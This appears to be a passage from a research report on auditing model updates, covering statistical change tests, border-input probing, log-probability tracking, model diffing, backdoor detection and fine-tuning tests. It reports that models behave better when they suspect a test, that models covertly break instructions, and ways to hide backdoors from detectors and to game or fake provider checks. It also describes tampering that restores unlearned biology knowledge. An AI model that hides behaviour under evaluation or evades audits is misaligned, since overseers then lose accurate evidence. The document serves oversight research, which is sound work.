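The network's output always lies between −½ and ½. If the models differ by no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most exp(ε), so the bettor's expected wealth doesn't grow. By a standard theorem, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Repeated checking would push an ordinary test's false-alarm rate well above 5%.

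Suppose φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) is 0.1 on every prompt. With a tolerance of ε = 0, the wealth grows by 10% per prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, reaching 20 takes 67 prompts. With ε = 0.1, the wealth shrinks slightly on each prompt, so the alarm never goes off.

To evaluate the strict version of the test, which has no tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. On the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected a difference within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. More distant checkpoints needed fewer prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

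They then trained five more copies of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks and measured toxicity again. With a tolerance of 0.0038, which matched the shift they got from changing only Llama 3's sampling settings, the test detected a change in all five. Toxicity rose most in a copy trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, which became more toxic than an "uncensored" Llama 3 trained to refuse less. A developer who ran the toxicity test only on updates that sounded risky might well have skipped that copy.

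The test has a drawback for approvers because it raises the alarm only when the data contradict the assumption that the shift is within tolerance, which makes it a version of the lenient rule. To apply the strict rule, an approver would have to ask instead for evidence that the shift is *smaller* than ε.

### Border inputs

Both tests use existing prompts, one from Wikipedia and the other from a public collection of toxicity prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead search for prompts on which a particular model's answer changes easily. They use *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. They call the method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

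Ties are useful because of what happens at low temperature. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap of *g* in logits, its probability at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)). Suppose an update raises the first token's lead by 0.01, a tiny amount:

| Gap before the update | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.01 | *T* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% → 50.25% | 50% → 73.1% | 50% → 99.995% |
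| 1 | 73.1% → 73.3% | stays at 100% | stays at 100% |

At normal temperature, a tester would need tens of thousands of answers to notice either change. At very low temperature, the model goes from splitting evenly between two answers on the tied prompt to almost always giving the same one, while its answers to the other prompt show no change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. They use the squared signal-to-noise ratio to measure how easy a small change is to detect. In the two-token case, that ratio is δ²*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*², where δ is the shift in the gap and *p* is the first token's probability. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* falls toward zero. If they aren't, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. The result holds for almost every direction the weights might move in, so the tester doesn't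 need to know what the developer changed.

Exact ties between two logits are common enough to find, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to the server noise that Horace He studied. That noise makes comparisons of single answers unreliable, but here the tester can use it to choose prompts.

The method has three steps:

1. Send very short random prompts to the reference model three times each, at the lowest temperature, and look only at the first token of each answer. Keep the prompts that produce more than one token.
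2. Send each of those prompts another 50 times and record which tokens appear. This set is the prompt's *support*.
3. To test for a change later, send the same prompts a few more times. If a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other, the supports don't match, and the test reports a change.

Three tries have a three-in-four chance of revealing an evenly tied prompt. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three is the most efficient number of tries unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. The share was far lower in nine open models, where 20,000 random prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or roughly 0.5% to 6%.

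On prompts with a two-way tie, the support test almost never misses a change but often reports one that didn't happen. It misses an update that breaks the tie only if all 50 reference answers were the token that won, which is practically impossible. But when the prompt is unchanged, all three new answers are the same token a quarter of the time, and the test wrongly reports a change. Ten new answers per prompt would reduce this to 0.2%.

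Chauvin and colleagues still used three answers per prompt in their experiments, but with a graded score, the total variation distance between the old and new answers averaged over five prompts. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three answers either split two to one, a distance of 1/6, or all agree, a distance of 1/2. If the tie has broken, they always agree. When all five ties remain, the three answers agree on every prompt only about once in 1,000 tests, so 15 one-token answers are enough to detect an update that breaks all five ties.

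### What TinyChange measures

To compare tests fairly, researchers need changes of graded size. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, created a benchmark for this called TinyChange, which produces 58 altered versions of an open model. Some versions are fine-tuned, either ordinarily or with LoRA, for between 1 and 512 steps with one example per step. Others have a fraction of their weights deleted or random noise added to every weight. The fine-tuning examples are real conversations between users and GPT-4. These resemble what the models already produce, so the changes from training on them should be hard to detect.

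The benchmark's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2025 experiments, Model Equality Testing scored 0.67, and a fixed set of 100 algebra questions from an exam benchmark scored 0.88. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost $146 a year with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. Tracking the probability of a single token scored higher than both and would cost 14 cents a year, but it requires access to more than the model's text. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method, which matters because developers use it often.

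For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues extended the benchmark to nine models and to much smaller changes, including the deletion of about one weight in a million. B3IT scored 0.90 at $2.2 a year. The next-best text-only method at that price, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61. Model Equality Testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, and no other text-only method reached 0.90 at any price they tried. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

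An AUC doesn't determine the exact distinguishing advantage, but it sets a minimum. If the tester picks the best alarm threshold for each altered model, an average AUC of 0.90 implies an average advantage of at least 0.55, and an average AUC of 0.61 implies at least 0.12.

### What choosing the prompts gains

Both scores come from text-only tests with the same yearly budget, so most of the gap between them comes from which prompts the testers chose and how they interpreted the answers. If Wikipedia snippets were border inputs as often as those random prompts were, a list of 25 snippets would include between zero and two border inputs, counting only the first token of each answer. Almost all of the budget would be spent on prompts that reveal very little at low temperature.

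B3IT is strictly still a fixed-prompt test, because the tester searches for prompts only on the reference model and finishes the list before seeing the updated one. Approvers always have a reference model, so they can do this search long before the next update arrives. Searching this way also lessens the theoretical concern that a fixed list may miss a difference altogether. That concern applies to differences in unknown places, but training shifts nearly all of a model's logits at least a little, so the tester only has to find prompts where a small shift is enough to change the output.

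However, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that border inputs are specific to one model and that the tester may have to find new ones each time the model changes. It instead uses one general list for every model, which keeps results comparable across versions and helps the tester spot slow drift.

Chauvin and colleagues found no border inputs on 22% of the commercial services they searched. Their method also fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that text is becoming a less reliable signal with AI agents, because their services often return only a structured action, such as a command to run, and the provider's own instructions alter the wording.

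Other researchers choose prompts whose answers help identify the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on the fact that language models are bad at picking random numbers. Each model has its own favourites, so the distribution of its one-token answers can identify it. But a provider who knows the prompts may be able to prepare for them. *KBF* (2026) cites work in which a cheaper model, after some fine-tuning, passed for the advertised one on this sort of check. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), an earlier study of deliberate deception concluded that output-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. Border inputs have greatly improved the odds of detecting a change when the provider isn't trying to hide anything. An approver who expects a provider to game the test should at least keep the list of prompts secret.

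### When choosing prompts doesn't help

In Hasan's distillation experiments, by contrast, a clever choice of prompts gained nothing. Hasan qualifies a claim of indistinguishability with four parameters, (ε, *q*, *t*, 𝔸), meaning that no distinguisher in the class 𝔸, with at most *q* queries and a computing budget of *t*, has an advantage above ε on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. Experimenters can test only some distinguishers in the class, so any advantage they find is a lower limit on ε.

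The suite had 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising, contradictory instructions, and questions near the limits of what a model should answer. Hasan used 4,000 to train the students and kept 1,000 for testing. In the main pair, the teacher was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the student was a Qwen model with half a billion.

Training raised the similarity in meaning between the two models' answers from 0.788 to 0.862, on a scale where 1 is identical. For this pair, the judge's advantage fell from 0.32 to 0.16 (0.158 to 0.081 on Hasan's own scale). Hasan left out the cases where the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which were more common after training. If these cases count as coin tosses, the advantage fell from 0.20 to 0.09. A trained classifier did better than the judge, with an advantage of 0.56 before training and 0.20 after.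 Neither the judge's advantage nor the classifier's could have been predicted from the similarity score alone.

The student was slower to match its teacher's refusals. With 500 training prompts, it agreed with its teacher 86.1% of the time about whether to refuse. With 4,000, agreement rose only to 87.6%, so the two still differed on about one prompt in eight. An approver who looked only at similarity in meaning would have missed this difference too.

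Hasan also tested a method that, after a first round of 500 training prompts, picked the prompts on which student and teacher disagreed most. It did not consistently beat random sampling spread evenly over the categories. With 2,000 prompts, random sampling reached a similarity of 0.853, and two versions of the disagreement method reached 0.852 and 0.851. With 4,000, every method used the whole training pool, so the differences between their scores, which ranged from 0.860 to 0.863, can only be noise. The differences with fewer prompts were no bigger.

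Hasan was choosing prompts to train a student, so the result is only indirect evidence about how to choose prompts for telling two models apart. But it does suggest why border inputs work so well. The property that makes them informative is known exactly from theory, and the tester can check for it with only three queries. Large disagreement is a much vaguer clue, and Hasan suspects that selecting for it favours odd, unrepresentative prompts at the expense of covering the full range of behaviour.

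### Asking more than once

A tester can also get more out of a fixed list by changing how the answers are scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, those five models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

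These rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual questions. The point about scoring still holds, because a single-try score doesn't distinguish between families a model can solve at least once and families it solves consistently. Across all 18 models, the first share exceeded the second by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

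An update can change a model's consistency without changing its average accuracy. Suppose the old model always fails the same 3 questions out of 100, while the new one fails every question 3% of the time. Both score 97% on average, so a tester who asks one random question once and sees only whether the answer is right has an advantage of zero. If the tester asks that question four times, the new model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers about 11.5% of the time and the old one never does, which gives the tester an advantage of 0.115. Repeating this for all 100 questions raises the advantage to nearly 1. The difference also matters to users, who can learn to avoid the three questions the old model fails but can't predict which questions the new one will get wrong.

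### Tiny changes and dangerous changes

These results are impressive by the standards of the distinguishing game, since a test that costs about $2 a year can usually detect one step of training on one conversation. But no approver would refuse to release a model because of one such step, and some of what these tests detect isn't a change to the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs with the same weights and settings. According to *KBF*, one comparison of commercial services found that in 10 of 34 cases, two providers' copies of the same model were further apart than two different models.

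The size of a statistical difference is also a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Across pairs of services running the same models, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. Some pairs had a large MMD and nearly equal scores, often because both services failed in different ways, with one producing faulty code and the other gibberish.

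Dangerous changes can instead have a small effect on average but a severe one in rare cases. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. The distance they measure is always smaller than the share of prompts on which the two models' scores differ. With the tolerance ε at 0.0038, their strictest non-zero setting in the toxicity tests, a change that affects fewer than 38 prompts in 10,000 is therefore within tolerance, however harmful the answers are. More samples won't help, because the test is designed to ignore differences within tolerance.

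B3IT would probably detect a change in a model with a backdoor, since the training that plants the backdoor also changes the weights. But it couldn't distinguish that change from the effect of a single training step on a harmless chat.

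## Tests that read logits and activations

A tester who sees a model's token probabilities can detect a small change with far fewer queries than one who sees only text. Activations and weights may also show what changed. An approver already knows that an ordinary update changed something, so learning what changed is more useful to them than detecting a change.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

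In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Along with that token, some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. One test compares ten replies from before a possible change with ten from after it. The tester averages each token's log probability over each set of ten and computes

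S = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of different tokens listed in the replies. If a reply doesn't list a token, the tester fills in the lowest value from that reply. Server noise makes the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the tester judges the size of S by shuffling the replies, as with the MMD.

Probabilities carry more information per query than sampled text. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. A sampled reply shows only whether the token came up, so a tester needs about 27,000 replies to tell the versions apart with 95% reliability. The log probability moves from −0.693 to −0.673. If server noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.01, three readings are enough. Each reading also covers several tokens, including some that are rarely sampled.

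On the TinyChange benchmark, the method had an AUC of 0.915. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues deleted about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when about 6% of the weights were deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since the longest of 16 improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. LoRA fine-tuning is probably hard to detect because it changes the weights so little. In a small Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary fine-tuning step.

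Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In their later experiments, B3IT used only text, cost about $2 a year, and approached the accuracy of log-probability tracking. The main advantage of log probabilities is now that they make it cheaper to detect that something has changed. They don't show whether the provider changed the model or only its servers.

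### Scoring answers with the old model's logits

A tester can also use logits from the reference model alone. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this for open models, which anyone can run locally, when the model under test returns only text. Their test has four steps:

1. Send a prompt once to the model under test and 100 times to the reference model.
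2. Score every answer with the reference model. Each token gets a rank (1 if the reference model gave it the highest probability, 2 for the next, and so on), and the score is the average logarithm of those ranks.
3. Find where the tested answer's score falls among the other 100. If it is higher than 87 of them, record 0.87.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and check whether the recorded numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

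If the two models are the same, the tested answer is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any rank. If the tested model more often picks tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, the ranks cluster near 1.

Zhu and colleagues considered a provider who sends only some requests to an altered model, and averaged their rank test's detection rate over every share of requests from none to all. For copies with weights stored in 4 bits, the rate was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. Gao and colleagues' MMD test scored 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 respectively with the same number of queries. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored about 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce. It detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

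The rank test was also unaffected by a trivial difference that caused a false alarm in the MMD test. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. Because the MMD test compared answers character by character, it reported a difference every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

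### Replaying the random draw

Much of the uncertainty in these tests comes from sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of it by having the provider and the tester share a seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" choices. Many systems sample a token by adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. With the seed and the reference model, a tester can work out which token the provider should have picked.

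Suppose token A has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.1, while token B has a logit of 4.8 and noise of 0.6. At temperature 1, adding the noise to the logits gives 5.1 for A and 5.4 for B, so the model should choose B. If the provider returned B, the score for that position is 0. If it returned A, the score is 0.3, the difference between the two sums. The tester averages this score over many tokens.

When the provider ran the correct model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

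In a second version of the test, the provider also sends a compressed record of its activations. Both sides multiply the thousands of activations at a token by the same random matrix, which reduces them to a handful of numbers, and the tester measures the distance between the two results. This version needed only two tokens, down from 300, to detect the 4-bit copy with the same accuracy, which is one of the few direct measurements of how much activation access helps. Fewer tokens are enough because the activations differ slightly at every token, whereas an altered model often produces the expected token more than 95% of the time, and a matching token gives no direct evidence of a change.

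A valid record of the activations shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards and send the resulting record.

Hardware noise also limits how small a change either version can detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that the basic token score could reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in one Qwen model when the provider and the tester used matching hardware, but not when several chip set-ups counted as equally acceptable. These tests work well for checking a developer's claim that an update only moved the model to new servers. For an ordinary update, they would only confirm that the weights have changed.

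### Looking for what changed

Software engineers review a new version of a program by reading the lines that changed. *Model Diffing*, an online glossary entry, describes the hope of reviewing the safety of AI models in the same way, by studying how each one differs from a version already in use. This is difficult because the changes are in billions of numbers, which someone has to interpret.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a *linear probe*. A tester runs the model on two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations **a** at one layer. The tester then fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* is high for one group and low for the other. The probe can then score any new text with very little computation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, cite probes that detect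 when a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave, but point out that building a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. For example, a probe for dishonesty won't detect a new weakness for flattery.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, start without a hypothesis. They compare two versions of a model on text that has nothing to do with the training between them:

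1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average over the texts. This gives one vector (a list of numbers) for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into the tokens it points towards.
4. Add a multiple of the vector to the new version's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers. Researchers call this *steering*.

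One of Minder and colleagues' test models was a Qwen model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The vectors translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

The test covered 33 models that had extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. A GPT-5 agent received the translated tokens and steered answers, and could send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had only ordinary answers, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the translated tokens and steered answers also got a high grade for specific details in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other agent.

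An approver shouldn't expect 91% on a real release, because Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left little or no readable trace. They think the traces come from overfitting, in which a model trained only on examples that share a theme shifts towards that theme everywhere. When they mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, adding one part web text to ten parts training data removed the trace, but the model also learned the planted facts less well.

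Some updates also change the model's architecture, so the old and new models' activations no longer correspond. One solution is a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe both models' activations with a shared set of features. Features that only one model uses are candidate differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies this to a Llama and a Qwen model, using 100 million pairs of activations. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that such tools are needed because the standard evaluations of each new model are essential but limited. However, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things. This makes them among the hardest features to interpret, although they are the ones an approver most needs to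 understand.

### Comparing text, logits, activations and weights

Logits can be more useful than activations, even to a tester who has both. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only logits. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 generic texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the old model and the new one, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on those lists. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text, and the increase can be far too small to affect the model's answers.

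This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part training data. It also helped a GPT-5 agent more. It did better with less access to the model because the testers made better use of that access. However, it needs logits for the whole vocabulary, and commercial services return only 5 to 20 values.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and then trained further to hide them. A single pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked high, matching the belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. An auditor might well follow up that clue, but other matches, such as "math" and "Tech", would mean much less to someone who hadn't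 seen the 52 beliefs.

Text alone can be enough when the change is visible in ordinary answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models in a pair. A language model then described how the answers differed and grouped the descriptions into general claims. A more complex method fed the same answers to a third model and counted which of its internal features were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Neither method used the activations of the models being compared, and the two performed about equally well. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found an undocumented increase in the use of tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

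Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. They detected real side effects, such as shorter answers, but not the assumption, which never appeared in the answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a tester with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between levels of access. They built backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In one, a code in the prompt makes the model bring up whales. They then looked for the backdoor in the output logits with Kocher and colleagues' method, in the activations with Minder and colleagues' method, and in the weights. For the weights, they subtracted the old matrix from the new one at each layer and split the difference into simple parts:

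ΔW = Σ σᵢ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ.

Here **v**ᵢ is a pattern in the layer's input, **u**ᵢ is what the layer newly adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The strongest **u**ᵢ were translated into tokens to check how high a word like "whale" ranked.

On plain backdoors, the logit method did as well as any other. Petrowitsch and colleagues then retrained each backdoor with a penalty for differing from the original model when the trigger was absent. This pushed the telltale tokens far down the logit and activation rankings, because both methods depend on traces that appear when the model processes ordinary text. The best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. It ranked a telltale token in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which included backdoors trained with and without the penalty.

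Shuffling a network's hidden units, which leaves every output the same, hid the backdoor from the weight-based method but not from the other two. No single method withstood both tricks. An auditor with the weights can run all three, which is a better argument for giving auditors the weights than the results of any one method.

### Models that recognise a test

Activations may matter most when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose that, both before and after an update, a model secretly breaks its instructions in 20% of the tasks it treats as real and 5% of those it treats as tests. If the old version recognises 10% of the tests, its measured rate is 18.5%. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate is 11%. The two versions behave identically in use, even though the update looks like a large improvement.

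Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives figures for this effect from a joint project with OpenAI that tested OpenAI's o3. Like many recent models, o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers edited that reasoning, which a tester with ordinary text access can't do. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are strong evidence that the speculation reduces covert actions.

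Editing the reasoning works only if the model writes down its suspicion. In an analysis reported in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic studied the model with probes and a tool that translates activations into text. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. In other Anthropic work, translations from a tool called a natural language autoencoder showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

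Access to activations also allows an experiment like the one on o3 without editing the text. Anthropic suppressed internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An approver could ask the developer to do the same with the reference model and the updated model. If the update's advantage on safety tests disappears when awareness is suppressed in both models, the new version may only be better at recognising tests.

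### How far to trust the readings

There is no ground truth for what a model represents, so false positives are hard to rule out. Suppose a probe catches every case of evaluation awareness but also flags 5% of the other cases. If the true rate were 1.5%, the probe would flag about 6.4% of all cases. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with tests, such as unusually tidy prompts.

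Controls help reveal false detections. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in these harmless models. In one, a method for finding triggers ranked the correct token first or second among all tokens for some backdoors, but it ranked that token just as high in the controls. The method showed that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, but not whether the trigger would make it misbehave. An auditor who compared each suspect only with its original model would have wrongly flagged the harmless models.

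Steering and suppression need controls too, since disturbing a network's activations in any direction can change its behaviour. Minder and colleagues reset their models' activations to the old values along the direction of the trace, then did the same along 64 other directions for comparison. In two of three models, resetting the trace made the model better at predicting ordinary web text, which the researchers expected if the trace came from overfitting. In a small Gemma model, the control directions also had noticeable effects on ordinary text, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the trace.

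The main alternative to reading logits and activations is reading a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research considers that insufficient on its own, partly because safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning. If an updated model mentions being tested less often than its predecessor, it may be recognising fewer tests or just writing down less of its reasoning.

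## Tests that fine-tune the model

A fine-tuning test briefly trains both versions of a model in the same way and compares how their behaviour changes. The tester picks a small data set, such as a few hundred questions with correct answers, trains a copy of each version on it, and scores the copies every few steps on questions kept out of the training. The scores form a learning curve for each version. If the updated model learns a skill in 10 steps and the reference model needs 200, the two differ in a way that may not have shown up at all in their answers before training.

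The test therefore measures how a model could easily change, as well as how it behaves now. This matters to an approver if customers can fine-tune the model, if its weights are public or might be stolen, or if some untried prompt could have the same effect as a little training. Reading logits or activations can't replace access to fine-tuning, because two networks can have the same logits and activations and still learn differently.

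### Matching outputs, different learning speeds

The clearest separation comes from research on unlearning, which means removing an ability from a model that already has it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built two pairs of small models:

- **Language.** One model with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Its counterpart, with the same design, trained on 1 billion tokens of English.
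- **Arithmetic.** One model with 300 million weights trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with English text. Its counterpart got more English in place of the multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues call the counterpart an oracle, because it shows what perfect removal would look like. They then trained the more knowledgeable model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities, including on Korean text or on multiplication and division. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

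KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the oracle's distribution over the next token and Q is the copying model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In both settings it fell towards zero. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0002 would limit a tester who sees one sampled token to an advantage of 0.01.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on the missing material for 500 steps and measured performance every five steps. In both settings, the model that had once learned the material relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The gap appeared at all ten learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights).

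Copying the oracle might itself have prepared a model to learn Korean, since the copying used Korean text. To check, Lee and colleagues trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle on the same text. Its divergence from the oracle also fell towards zero, but it then learned the missing material about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models had nearly the same outputs, but only the one that had previously known Korean learned it quickly, so its speed must have come from something in its weights that the copying had not removed.

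A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, and the task is to return *x* unchanged. In one version *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and in the other *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.01, so both output zero for every input. Suppose we train both on the input 1. Each step adds 0.1 × error × *b* to *a*, and 0.1 × error × *a* to *b*, where the error is 1 − *ab*. The first version gets halfway to the right answer in 6 steps, and the second takes 56. Copying the oracle has much the same effect as setting *a* to zero, because the model stops showing the ability but keeps most of the mechanism that produces it.

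A sensitive logit test might still tell the copying model from the oracle, because the divergence approached zero without reaching it. But the tester would see only a slight shift in probabilities, such as any harmless update causes, and couldn't tell from it that one of the models would be able to read Korean after a few steps of fine-tuning.

Ordinary unlearning methods leave the same kind of residue. One cut the arithmetic model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but a little training restored it. The ability came back much more slowly when Lee and colleagues distilled the unlearned model into a network with random weights before retraining it. To save compute, they also tried mixing random noise into the old weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair.

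The way a developer produces an update can therefore matter even when the outputs are the same. However, these models were tiny, and half of the language model's training text was Korean, so the ability was unusually well established. A dangerous skill that makes up a very small share of the training data may leave less of a trace in the model.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast of attacks

If a developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service, an attacker can only use prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model can reveal its vulnerability to prompts that nobody has tried yet. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. Eight checkpoints from each method, plus one publicly released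 model, gave them 65 versions to attack.

Five of their attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, where guessing earns 25%, for the original model and the best checkpoint from three of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
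|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting and tamper attack resistance seem equally good defences when tested with prompts, but they are 30 points apart when tested with tampering. However, the more resistant model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is of little use to a developer.

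For each of the 65 versions, Che and colleagues compared the best of the five prompt attacks with the better of two kinds of fine-tuning aimed at restoring the knowledge. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that the researchers building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of a model's weakness to new prompts, meaning that it usually does not understate that weakness.

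A tampering test can greatly overstate the risk from ordinary users. With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack gained 2 points, while tampering gained 40. An approver who treated the 40 points as the risk from ordinary users would have rejected a model that withstood every prompt attack tried, and probably most other models too.

Milder tampering was better for forecasting the success of prompt attacks, as opposed to setting an upper limit on it. Disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text all tended to succeed on the same model versions as the prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, but deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text still predicted its success to some extent. When a statistical model used four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, including tampering results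 raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

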